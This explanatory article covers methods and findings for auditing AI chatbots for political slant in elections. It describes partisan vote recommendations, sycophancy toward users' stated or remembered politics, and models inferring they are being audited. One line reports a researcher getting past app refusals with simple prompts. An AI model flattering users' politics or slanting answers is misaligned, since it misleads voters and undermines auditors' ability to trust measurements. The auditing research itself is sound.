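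In an audit for shading, any slant that the grader applies equally to every topic cancels out. If the grader adds 0.4 in favour of the left to every pair, each d(t) and the measured general lean rise by 0.4, but the difference between d(t) and the average for comparable topics stays the same. Only a slant specific to the topic can distort the result. For example, a Chinese model that follows the official line on Taiwan would be a poor grader of answers about Taiwan, even if it graded answers about American taxes well.

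An auditor can also test the grader on answers with a known slant. For example, the auditor could take a balanced answer about Dorsey and move the criticism to the top or delete one of his successes. If the score doesn't change, the grader can't detect that kind of slant, and a clean result from it is weak evidence that the slant is absent.

### When the two sides deserve different answers

Accurate answers can look slanted in a paired-query audit. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased because the facts favoured one side.

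In some of Anthropic's requests, the user asks what research supports a position. If one position has far more research behind it, an honest model will give one user a longer and stronger list, and the grader may fail the pair. The model could pass by padding the weaker list or trimming the stronger one, but that would be false balance. So a perfect score may not be the right target, and Gemini's 97% isn't necessarily better than Claude's 94%.

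Subtracting comparable topics doesn't solve this problem. A bribery conviction on Dorsey's record would make the formula indicate shading even if every answer were accurate. To rule this out, the auditor has to hold the facts constant.

Invented candidates with identical records would do that, but a chatbot has no learned associations with invented people, so an audit that used only them would miss a slant against the real Dorsey. Another option is to attach real names to identical material. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's.

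They asked each model to vote for or against every motion, first with no party named and then with the motion attributed to each party in turn. The text of the motion never changed. Because the persuasive passages that introduce a motion could have influenced the vote, the researchers included only the part that demands action. For each party they calculated

EBI(party) = (share of motions supported with the party named − share supported with no party named) × 100%

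If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 540 when they appear to come from one party, that party's Entity Bias Index (EBI) is −6%. The test can detect small effects because it uses many motions. If a party's name changed the vote on a tenth of the Dutch motions, the sample-size formula implies that the test could detect a net drop in support of about 1.7 percentage points.

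Support fell most clearly for right-wing parties. GPT-4o mini's support dropped markedly in all three countries when the motion seemed to come from a right-wing party, and GPT-3.5 reacted especially strongly to the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Some models reacted to any party name. Mistral-7B became less favourable to nearly all the Norwegian parties, while Llama 2 generally became more favourable to parties in all three countries. To find out whether a model singles out one party, the auditor should therefore subtract the model's average reaction to all parties from its reaction to that one, as in the formula for shading. An additional drop for Vox alone would be shading, while lower support for every right-wing party is closer to a general lean.

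These results are a poor guide to current chatbots, because Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and small open models, which are all old by now. The votes were also one-word answers, so they don't show what a model would emphasise or leave out. An auditor could easily use the same design to measure that, by asking a current chatbot for a 200-word assessment of the same motion under each party's name and having a grader compare the assessments.

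Even this design doesn't make the two sides completely equal, because a party's name is information. A motion to "review" asylum rules probably means something different coming from a party that wants fewer refugees than from one that wants more, and a sensible person might vote differently. Real names can also make a scenario implausible. In *Poli-Bias*, when two countries were in conflict or tension, the two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of them in 22% and 14% of pairs. When the researchers removed pairs with refusals or rejected premises, the less even model's score improved from 4.96 to 3.27. Precise motions and plausible scenarios reduce these problems, and auditors can report rejected premises separately from slanted analysis.

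Swapping names doesn't help when the question is about the candidates' records. For these questions, the auditor could list in advance the facts that a fair answer about each candidate should contain, and score each answer against that candidate's list. If the answer about Lindqvist includes nine of her ten facts and the answer about Dorsey only five of his ten, the gap is evidence of slant even if his record is worse. People will argue about what belongs on the lists, but they can read them.

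### Requests that people really make

Matching the requests in a paired-query audit makes the results informative, but it also makes the requests unnatural. People write in fragments, with spelling mistakes and often in anger, and OpenAI found that emotionally charged requests are more likely to bring out bias. People also ask about different things than the audits do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue were more common. Audits that request persuasive essays and funny stories about political positions may therefore reveal little about what voters see.

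*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,600 real X posts by politicians in 23 countries instead of questions written for the test. Half the posts came from ruling parties and half from opposition parties. The researchers presented each post in seven ways: five multiple-choice questions about the model's stance, one request to reply to the politician, and one request to comment while sharing the post. They excluded a model's response to a post if the model's stance depended too much on the format. This check is useful because a slant that appears in only one format may be a product of the question.

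But real posts don't come in matched pairs. If a model supports more of the opposition's posts than the government's, the opposition may have written about more popular things that month. Osman and colleagues can identify which positions a model supports, but not whether it would treat the same position differently if someone else expressed it. The researchers also made the set of posts less natural by translating them into English and removing any that contained links or mentioned other accounts. Informal text is also harder to grade. Human reviewers agreed with the AI grader on 31 of 35 replies but only 28 of 35 comments.

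If a chatbot consistently treats Dorsey worse in carefully matched requests, it has a slant, even if no voter would phrase a question that way. Artificial wording matters more when an audit finds no slant, because one might appear only in the kinds of questions the auditor didn't ask. Anthropic acknowledges a related gap in its own test, which grades one answer to one short request, whereas a voter may follow up several times.

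Auditors can make paired questions about candidates both realistic and matched by collecting questions that voters have typed, keeping the mistakes and anger, and changing only the name. For example, "why hasnt dorsey fixed the permits yet" works equally well with Lindqvist's name because both candidates drew criticism for the same delays.

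## What audits of chatbots around elections found

On October 21, 2026, thirteen days before the US midterms, a research team called Convovo asked two AI models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, leads the team. Convovo queried OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 through their APIs, with web search on. In its prompt, the team named the race but not the candidates, asked for one name, and told the model not to hedge or describe both sides without choosing. It asked each model about every race three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

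When the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican about 92% of the time. Antipov (2026) reports in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that the two agreed in fewer than 10% of the races. The table uses the counts that 林 (2026), a Taiwanese journalist, drew from Convovo's public data for *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

| Answers with search on | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
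|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Named someone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

The headline percentages exclude refusals, which made up 22% of GPT's answers and 26% of Grok's. With refusals included, Democrats made up 75% of GPT's answers and Republicans 66% of Grok's.

Even these lower figures measure how consistently a model chose one party, not how strongly its answers favour that party. As in the Japanese study, a model required to give a single name can make the same choice every time even when its preference is slight.

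The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT aims to be objective by default in political conversations and that the API test doesn't reflect what its users normally see. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) supports this, finding outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers from the app. But according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Parikh got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations much like those from the API. Businesses also build products on the API, and those products may lack the app's safeguards.

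When researching the races, GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. Grok linked to X in 41% of its answers, to a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%, and to the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, though it also used general references such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) notes that GPT leaned on outlets with OpenAI content partnerships, which may explain part of its mix of sources.

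Grok's use of conservative sources may depend on the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used to answer voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. Models probably use pages that make endorsements, such as voter guides, when told to name one candidate, and news when asked an ordinary question about a race.

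### The same races without search

Convovo repeated the test in 30 races with search off, this time supplying the candidates' names. GPT still named the Democrat in 24 races, named the Republican in one and refused to answer in five. Grok named the Democrat in three races and refused in 27.

With search turned off, current web pages can't reach the model, so any remaining slant must come from its weights or from instructions the company adds. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of its 25 choices, almost the same share as with search on. Grok's Republican picks disappeared. Parikh concludes that GPT's decision is already largely in its weights, while Grok's depends mainly on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

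The conclusion about GPT is fairly secure. Twenty-five choices is a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if GPT's true rate of choosing Democrats were below about 80%. GPT also had little information about most of these candidates beyond what the prompt supplied, which suggests that it was responding mainly to their party.

The evidence about Grok is weaker because it refused 27 times, and a refusal doesn't reveal which candidate a model would otherwise have named. Grok named a Democrat in three answers, which hints that its weights don't strongly favour Republicans, but three answers are very little evidence.

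Convovo also ran all 479 races without search, using a version of the prompt that listed the candidates and their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 races (92%) and GPT in 43 (9%), so Grok's 30-race result was not due to chance. However, as 林 points out, this run both removed search and added information about the candidates. Grok may simply refuse more often when a prompt lists candidates with their parties. If Grok went back to picking Republicans when given the same list with search on, search would be the likely reason for the difference.

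Separating the model's bias from the web's would still be hard, because the model writes the search terms. Begeek reports that GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican opponent. The pages it found would then favour the Democrat even if the web as a whole did not. Grok compared both candidates more often, and it was more likely to pick the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a serious controversy, so its choice was not fixed in advance.

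An auditor could separate the two causes by giving GPT and Grok the same pages about a race. If they still chose opposite candidates, differences in the pages could not explain the disagreement. If they now chose the same candidate, the earlier disagreement would have come from the pages each model had retrieved.

### The extra text in Grok's requests

Convovo added no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens of input, roughly 900 words of English. The team could not read or remove this text. Parikh thinks it may be hidden instructions, but Antipov notes that nobody outside xAI knows where it comes from or how much it affects the answers.

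An instruction to favour Republicans would take up only a small part of that space, but there are also mundane explanations. A model that can search the web needs a description of the search tool, and companies often add the date, safety rules and directions for citing sources. The number of tokens does not show whether they include a partisan instruction.

The extra text shows that querying Grok through the API tests more than its weights. It also complicates the comparison between the runs with and without search. If xAI adds the text only when search is on, turning search off removed both the text and the web pages, and either could have caused the Republican picks. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts, and publishing this text would clear up much of the uncertainty.

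### Which parties come up in neutral answers

A chatbot can also favour a party by mentioning it more often. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) counted mentions in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and again before the US presidential election that November. Their queries named no party or politician. A typical one was "who should I vote for", followed by the name of the election.

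Automated browsers typed the queries into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 US counties, scrolling and pausing as a person would. The researchers put longer versions of the queries to Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and to ChatGPT, which could not. Nearly all the data come from the search engines, which returned about 4,360 pages of results, compared with 205 answers from the two language models.

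It isn't obvious whether a fair system would mention every party equally often, in proportion to its vote, or in line with the news. Damião and colleagues therefore compared how often each party was mentioned with its result in the previous election, its current polling and its share of coverage in popular news outlets.

In Europe, the search engines mentioned the radical right disproportionately often. On Google, its share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its previous election results, 30 points above its polling and 17 points above its share of news coverage. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it received more mentions than all other political groups combined.

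In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two parties about equally often, though they consistently mentioned the Democrats slightly less. When the query was about the most important issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% if the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, is excluded. The other three search engines were fairly balanced, with a slight tilt towards Democratic priorities.

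The language models were more balanced. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than votes or polls would predict, but not more than news coverage would. It also mentioned the Greens more than most of the baselines would predict. In the United States, the two models rarely named politicians. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the whole population, but issues that mattered mainly to Republicans came up almost twice as often as those that mattered mainly to Democrats. Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled Bing's, which Microsoft also owns. If Copilot took its pages from Bing, any slant in Bing's results could have passed into Copilot's answers.

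The findings about ChatGPT and Copilot are tentative because the European part of the study had only 128 answers from language models, about 26 per country, and some of those were refusals. Whether ChatGPT overrepresented the radical right also depends on the baseline, since its mentions of it were in line with news coverage.

Counting mentions also ignores tone, so a warning about a radical-right party counts the same as praise for it. Visibility is still worth measuring, because Damião and colleagues cite evidence that it can influence voters whatever the tone. But an answer can name a party often without describing it favorably, so these counts can't be compared directly with the scores from a paired-query audit.

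### How answers changed during the 2024 campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. This let them check whether answers changed from month to month, which an audit carried out in a single week can't do. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606. Fortune (2025) puts the number of responses at more than 16 million. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design remains useful.

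Some questions had answers that the campaign should not have changed, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. Others had answers that depended on events, such as the controversies surrounding a candidate. A small set covered subjects unrelated to the election, such as mathematics and medicine. If answers about a candidate's past suddenly change, the company has probably changed the model. If the answers about mathematics stay the same, the change may be specific to politics, such as a new election safeguard.

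To compare millions of answers, Cen and colleagues used software to convert each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine distance between the lists for two answers, u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, which means the answers have much the same content, and 1 when the lists are unrelated. It can detect changes across thousands of questions, but on its own it does not show which side a change favours.

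The answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some abrupt shifts coincided with announced model updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but appeared across many questions. Eight models had no internet access, so news reports can't have reached them, and the researchers set those models to minimise random variation. Changes by the companies are therefore the most likely cause. Cen and colleagues suggest that some companies may have adjusted their safeguards after debates or scandals, but they couldn't trace shifts to specific events.

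The researchers used the 22 versions of each question to test how easily an added phrase could change the answer, which an audit using only one version would miss. Some phrases stated an identity, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", and others gave an instruction, such as to explain the reasoning or be concise. Every model was sensitive to stated identities to some degree. In the researchers' initial analysis, Gemini's answers changed the most, followed by Claude's and then GPT's. The largest changes came on questions about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election.

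Cen and colleagues also asked the models which candidate best fitted various descriptions. The models linked Trump most often with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". This could reflect a slant in the models or an accurate summary of what people had written about the two candidates. The models rated all the candidates about equally on the word "weak", despite heavy news coverage of Joe Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues suspect that a safeguard on that subject was responsible. If they are right, a measure intended to prevent insults also affected how the models described Biden's best-known difficulty.

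Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers worked out implied predictions from other answers. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of Harris voters, 80% of Trump voters and 56% of all voters will call the economy poor. If only those two candidates received votes, and Harris's share is h, then

56 = 30h + 80(1 − h)

which gives h = 0.48, a narrow Trump win. The researchers' calculation also included Biden voters, because their survey began before he withdrew. The implied winner changed with the exit-poll question, even for the same model. The models evidently had no consistent prediction hidden behind their refusals, and one indirect question would have been a poor guide to what they "believed".

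The study cost $33,482, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. It used APIs because the chatbot apps limited the number of questions and could personalize answers based on earlier chats. Avoiding this would have required creating new accounts every day.

By 2026, others were collecting answers from consumer products on a large scale. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a public tracker that takes daily measurements, lists 274,931 answers. It mostly covers close Senate races, but it also includes one district of Alaska's state senate. Few people would otherwise notice slanted answers about a race that small, and daily records would make it possible to check afterwards whether the answers had changed shortly before the vote.

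### Errors about how to vote

Many election audits test accuracy rather than slant. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, found that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead people and affect their ability to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% of answers were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline or a way to prove one's identity.

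GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The rates were much lower for Grok 4.3 (66%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (63%) and Muse Spark (61%).

States United's *AI and Elections*, a study from before the midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' common questions, although accuracy was improving.

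These errors matter because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. They are evidence of political slant only if they affect one side more. If a chatbot gives everyone the wrong date for Election Day, it misleads Democrats and Republicans alike. But an error about postal ballots could do more harm to the party whose supporters vote by post more often. Errors could also be more common in places where one party is strong.

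An auditor can check this by comparing error rates. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of voting questions wrong for Republican-leaning counties and 18% for Democratic-leaning ones. With 1,000 answers for each group, the eight-point gap would be about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If the overall error rate were about 14%, the auditor would need roughly 1,200 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap of four points.

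A chatbot's errors can affect some voters more than others without anyone intending it. For example, if states run by one party had recently changed their voting rules, a chatbot that relied on old web pages would make more mistakes about those states.

A chatbot could get every voting deadline right and still treat one candidate worse than another, so audits that combine accuracy and slant in one score are hard to use as evidence of slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, but the 90% figure does not show how many answers favoured a party.

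### Lean, shading and intent in these results

Convovo provides the clearest evidence of a general lean. GPT chose Democrats across hundreds of races, regardless of the candidates, and Grok chose Republicans almost as consistently when it could search. This lean appeared when a prompt required the model to name one candidate, so it doesn't show that either model's ordinary answers are equally partisan.

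Shading would appear in Convovo's data as a departure from the usual pattern. GPT named Republicans in 2.6% of its major-party choices. If those choices were scattered at random, the chance of it naming the Republican all three times in even one of the 479 races would be under 1%. Three Republican picks in one race would therefore point to something particular about that race, which could be shading against the Democrat or a scandal that any fair adviser would take into account.

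The same method could hardly detect extra bias against a Republican, because GPT was already choosing the Democrat nearly every time. To detect it, an auditor would need answers that can vary by degree, such as descriptions of each candidate's record. The 2024 trait questions covered only Biden, Harris and Trump, so they can't show whether the models would have described another Republican the same way as Trump.

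The Japanese study comes closer to finding shading, since the jump in recommendations for the Communist Party depended on the issue a voter raised. European search results gave prominence to the radical right rather than the right as a whole, but this finding concerns search engines and measures attention, not favourable treatment. NewsGuard's audit counted citations of partisan news sites, so it can't establish shading either.

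None of these audits shows intent. Political donations by the companies' leaders may suggest a motive for the opposite results from GPT and Grok, but they don't show that anyone changed a model's answers. Elon Musk has given more than $445 million in support of Republican candidates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, long gave to Democrats but has supported more Republicans in recent years, and Begeek reports that he said he was not funding the 2026 election. Evidence of deliberate changes would have to come from inside the companies, as it did in February 2025, when users found the instruction about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt.

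## When the answer depends on who is asking

Convovo's audit of 479 races and the 2024 study of 16 million answers both queried models through APIs, so the models had no information about the person asking beyond what the request contained. A voter's account may hold months of conversations. If a chatbot's slant depends on those conversations, an audit from a blank account measures only the slant in answers to users with no history.

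Suppose a chatbot describes Lindqvist and Dorsey fairly, except that it plays down Dorsey's 3,000 homes to users who have mentioned that they rent. An auditor with a new account would find nothing wrong. The renters would not notice either, because, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, such differences can be seen only by comparing conversations. In Timoneda's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 never took a position on abortion when it knew nothing about the user, but it took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users. It refused in 97% of its answers to all other users.

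An auditor can pose as different kinds of people, but has to guess which traits matter and run many more tests. Finding a shift of 0.5 on any of 150 topics took about 11,850 pairs of requests. Checking ten kinds of user on each topic against a blank account would take about 330,000 pairs, because it requires 1,500 comparisons, each with noise from two sets of answers.

The usual reason for such differences is probably sycophancy, not a plan to target anyone. During training, people rank several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they ranked highest. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of training can make sycophancy worse, and that larger models agree more with users described to them as liberal or conservative.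 Personalization makes this worse by giving the model more information about what a user believes.

### Six models and a one-sentence introduction

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a user's stated politics could move a model's answers. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to three questionnaires: the 62-statement Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. The models answered through an API, without a system prompt, by choosing one of the listed options.

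Pew had already asked thousands of Americans the survey questions, so the researchers could calculate whether each model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'. When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

The researchers then added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" to each of the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, and changed nothing else. The table shows the range across the six models.

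| Who the asker claimed to be | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

For the conservative Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most of these questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from the left half of the scale to the right half. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed in the left half.

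Progressive askers had much less effect. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and voters' answers. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had little room to move further left. The exact ratio means little because the leftward shift was close to zero, and that shift disappeared when the researchers averaged four answers per question.

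One objection is that the models may have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect, but argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). They reason that a model with firm views would have resisted the shift.

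This argument is weak. With only six models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. We would also expect the correlation if every model simply followed an instruction to answer like a conservative, because they would all end up in roughly the same place and those that started furthest away would move most.

### Guessing who the auditor is

The researchers also tested what the models assumed when the request didn't say who was asking. For the 30 most partisan questions, they had each model state which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. With no identity stated, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, much closer to the 87% for a progressive Democrat than to the 19% for a conservative Republican.

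In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or someone similar, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit the auditor it infers is asking.

The models clearly recognise an audit, but this recognition may not cause much of the left lean. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the imagined asker at 3.9, almost in the middle. They may have named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted simply because they considered it correct.

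The researchers also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a mailed survey. If the models had leaned left mainly to please an academic, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. None of the three introductions changed the average distance from Democrats' answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.035. Introducing the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by 0.47 on the same questions.

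The baseline lean is probably mostly real, and Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that it would vanish under a neutral prompt. But it poorly predicts the answers a user gets after telling the model that they are a Republican.

### Memory on and memory off

Few voters tell a chatbot which party they support. To find out how ChatGPT answers in ordinary accounts, the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton University team, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, a browser extension sent questions about the election through the participants' own accounts. In one question, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race.

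The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT. Any information ChatGPT had about their politics came from earlier conversations. Its memory feature condenses those conversations into notes for later use, even when the user hasn't asked it to save anything.

The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats matter because, with one answer per setting, the researchers could not have told the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers. With two, they could subtract it:

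memory effect = average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average gap between two answers with the same setting

Suppose the slant scores of a memory-on and a memory-off answer differ by 0.9 points on average, and the scores of two memory-off answers differ by 0.8. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.9 points. With a second memory-on answer, the researchers can also check whether memory merely makes answers more erratic.

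Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which were generated using memory.

The gap between memory-on and memory-off answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two memory-off answers, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. This figure measures the size of the difference, not its direction. The researchers also found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the movement is the same on both sides, memory makes the answers a Democrat and a Republican get to the same question differ by less than 0.2 points on a scale that spans six points.

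The slant changed most on questions about news. The change seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the team found no substantial differences in tone or sources, though answers with memory on were 3% shorter and linked to government websites slightly less often. The two outright endorsements among the 576 voting-advice answers both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so two cases are too few to show that memory was the cause.

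Individual answers sometimes moved much further than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For an Ohio Republican concerned about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, which shows that an answer can become more balanced as it moves towards the user's party.

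These results are preliminary, and when Princeton republished them on November 18, the team was still warning that the numbers might change. The evidence for movement towards the user's party is only moderately strong (p < 0.05). Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team studying how election answers vary by user also thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

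The comparison may also understate personalization. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access the user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the service. Any effect of this information would appear in all four answers, so the subtraction would remove it.

### Why one effect is so much larger

A fall of up to 62 percentage points and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation are in different units. The first is based on how many answers crossed the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans, and a small movement can push an answer across. The conservative introduction moved the average answer about 0.15 away from Democrats on a scale from 0 to 1. That sounds less dramatic than 62 points, but it is still a large change for one sentence to cause.

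The questionnaire study also made the user's identity far clearer. ChatGPT had to infer the Princeton participants' politics from whatever they had discussed with it, and someone who uses it for recipes and spreadsheets reveals little about their politics. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and asked them how accurately two models had inferred their politics. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The models' explanations of political topics reflected users' views more closely only where the models had inferred those views correctly. An average over all users therefore includes many whose views the model had not identified and so could not mirror.

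If a user gives a party label but no opinion on the issue, the model has to infer the opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested party labels and stated opinions separately on 13 models and found that a model's sensitivity to one did not predict its sensitivity to the other. The two together generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

The form of the answer also matters. A model that must choose a letter can accommodate the user only by changing its choice, while a model writing several paragraphs can give both sides and change only the emphasis. But the effect can still be large with open answers. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5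 averaged 6.8 without any information about the user, 8.4 with strongly liberal users, and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. The liberal users moved the answers nearly as much as the conservative ones, which supports the idea that progressive askers had little effect on the questionnaires because the answers had little room left to move in their direction.

Finally, the questionnaires went through an API, while the Princeton questions went through the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt can get different answers through each. ChatGPT's standing instructions may reduce sycophancy in the app, but neither study tested this.

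Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic a one-sentence memory about the user and asked them open questions about the midterms. Every model received the same ten search results for a question, so any change in the sources it cited came from the memory or from chance. Over 3,000 trials, the sentence "The user identifies as a Republican" shifted the first three citations to the right by as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and not statistically significant. Telling the models that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, jobs that lean strongly Democratic and Republican, had no significant effect.

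The contrast between party and occupation suggests that explicit identity explains a good part of the difference in effect size. The modest effect of an explicit party label suggests that open-ended answers also reduce the effect, though Hagar measured citations and not the slant of the text. Researchers would need to ask the same questions while changing one feature at a time to confirm either explanation.

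Some details in a user's memory affected answers more than the user's party did. A sentence naming a publisher the user liked made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited one. A model can cite such an article without endorsing it, but the citation still gives the user a link to it.

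### Looking for deliberate targeting

Sycophancy moves answers towards whatever the user already believes. Someone trying to swing an election would gain more by pushing undecided voters towards one candidate, or by discouraging the other candidate's supporters. The direction of the shift therefore helps distinguish sycophancy from deliberate manipulation. When answers move towards each user's own side, as in the Princeton audit, it looks like sycophancy, but a shift towards the same side for everyone, or only for undecided voters, would be harder to explain as sycophancy.

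Grok 4.3 partly fits the second pattern. When Timoneda's strongly liberal users explained their views on abortion, Grok argued for restrictions, but it accommodated conservative users. An older version, Grok 3, had accommodated both groups. The average position of the two versions was about the same, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the change. The change is consistent with xAI's public aim of offering an alternative to "woke" assistants, but Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which step in a system's development produced its behaviour.

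The questionnaire design can prove that a stated identity changes the model's answers, because the researchers vary only the identity. It would detect targeting trained into the weights if the trigger were one of the identities they tried, but not targeting through the app's instructions or memory, because they used neither.

The Princeton design includes the app and real memories, but its averages could hide an effect on a small target group. If someone had shifted the answers of 8 of the 160 participants by one standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.05 standard deviations. The comparison would have missed targeting by state entirely if ChatGPT used the user's location, which it has access to even with memory off.

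Finding shading aimed at particular users requires a comparison across both topics and people. Let d(t, u) be the average difference in how a chatbot treats the two sides on topic t when the user is of type u. Then

targeted shading(t, u) = [d(t, u) − d(t, blank account)] − average of the same difference over comparable topics

If being a renter moves answers about five similar mayoral races 0.1 points to the left, but moves answers about Lindqvist and Dorsey by 0.6, the extra 0.5 is specific to renters in that race. That extra shift could still have an innocent explanation. For example, many of those renters may have complained to the chatbot about Dorsey. An auditor can reduce this problem by building the accounts' histories from scratch. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used new ChatGPT accounts and gave some of them Republican or Democratic views through memory or custom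 instructions. Even then, the auditor controls what goes into the conversations but not what ChatGPT remembers from them, which it selects by an undisclosed method.

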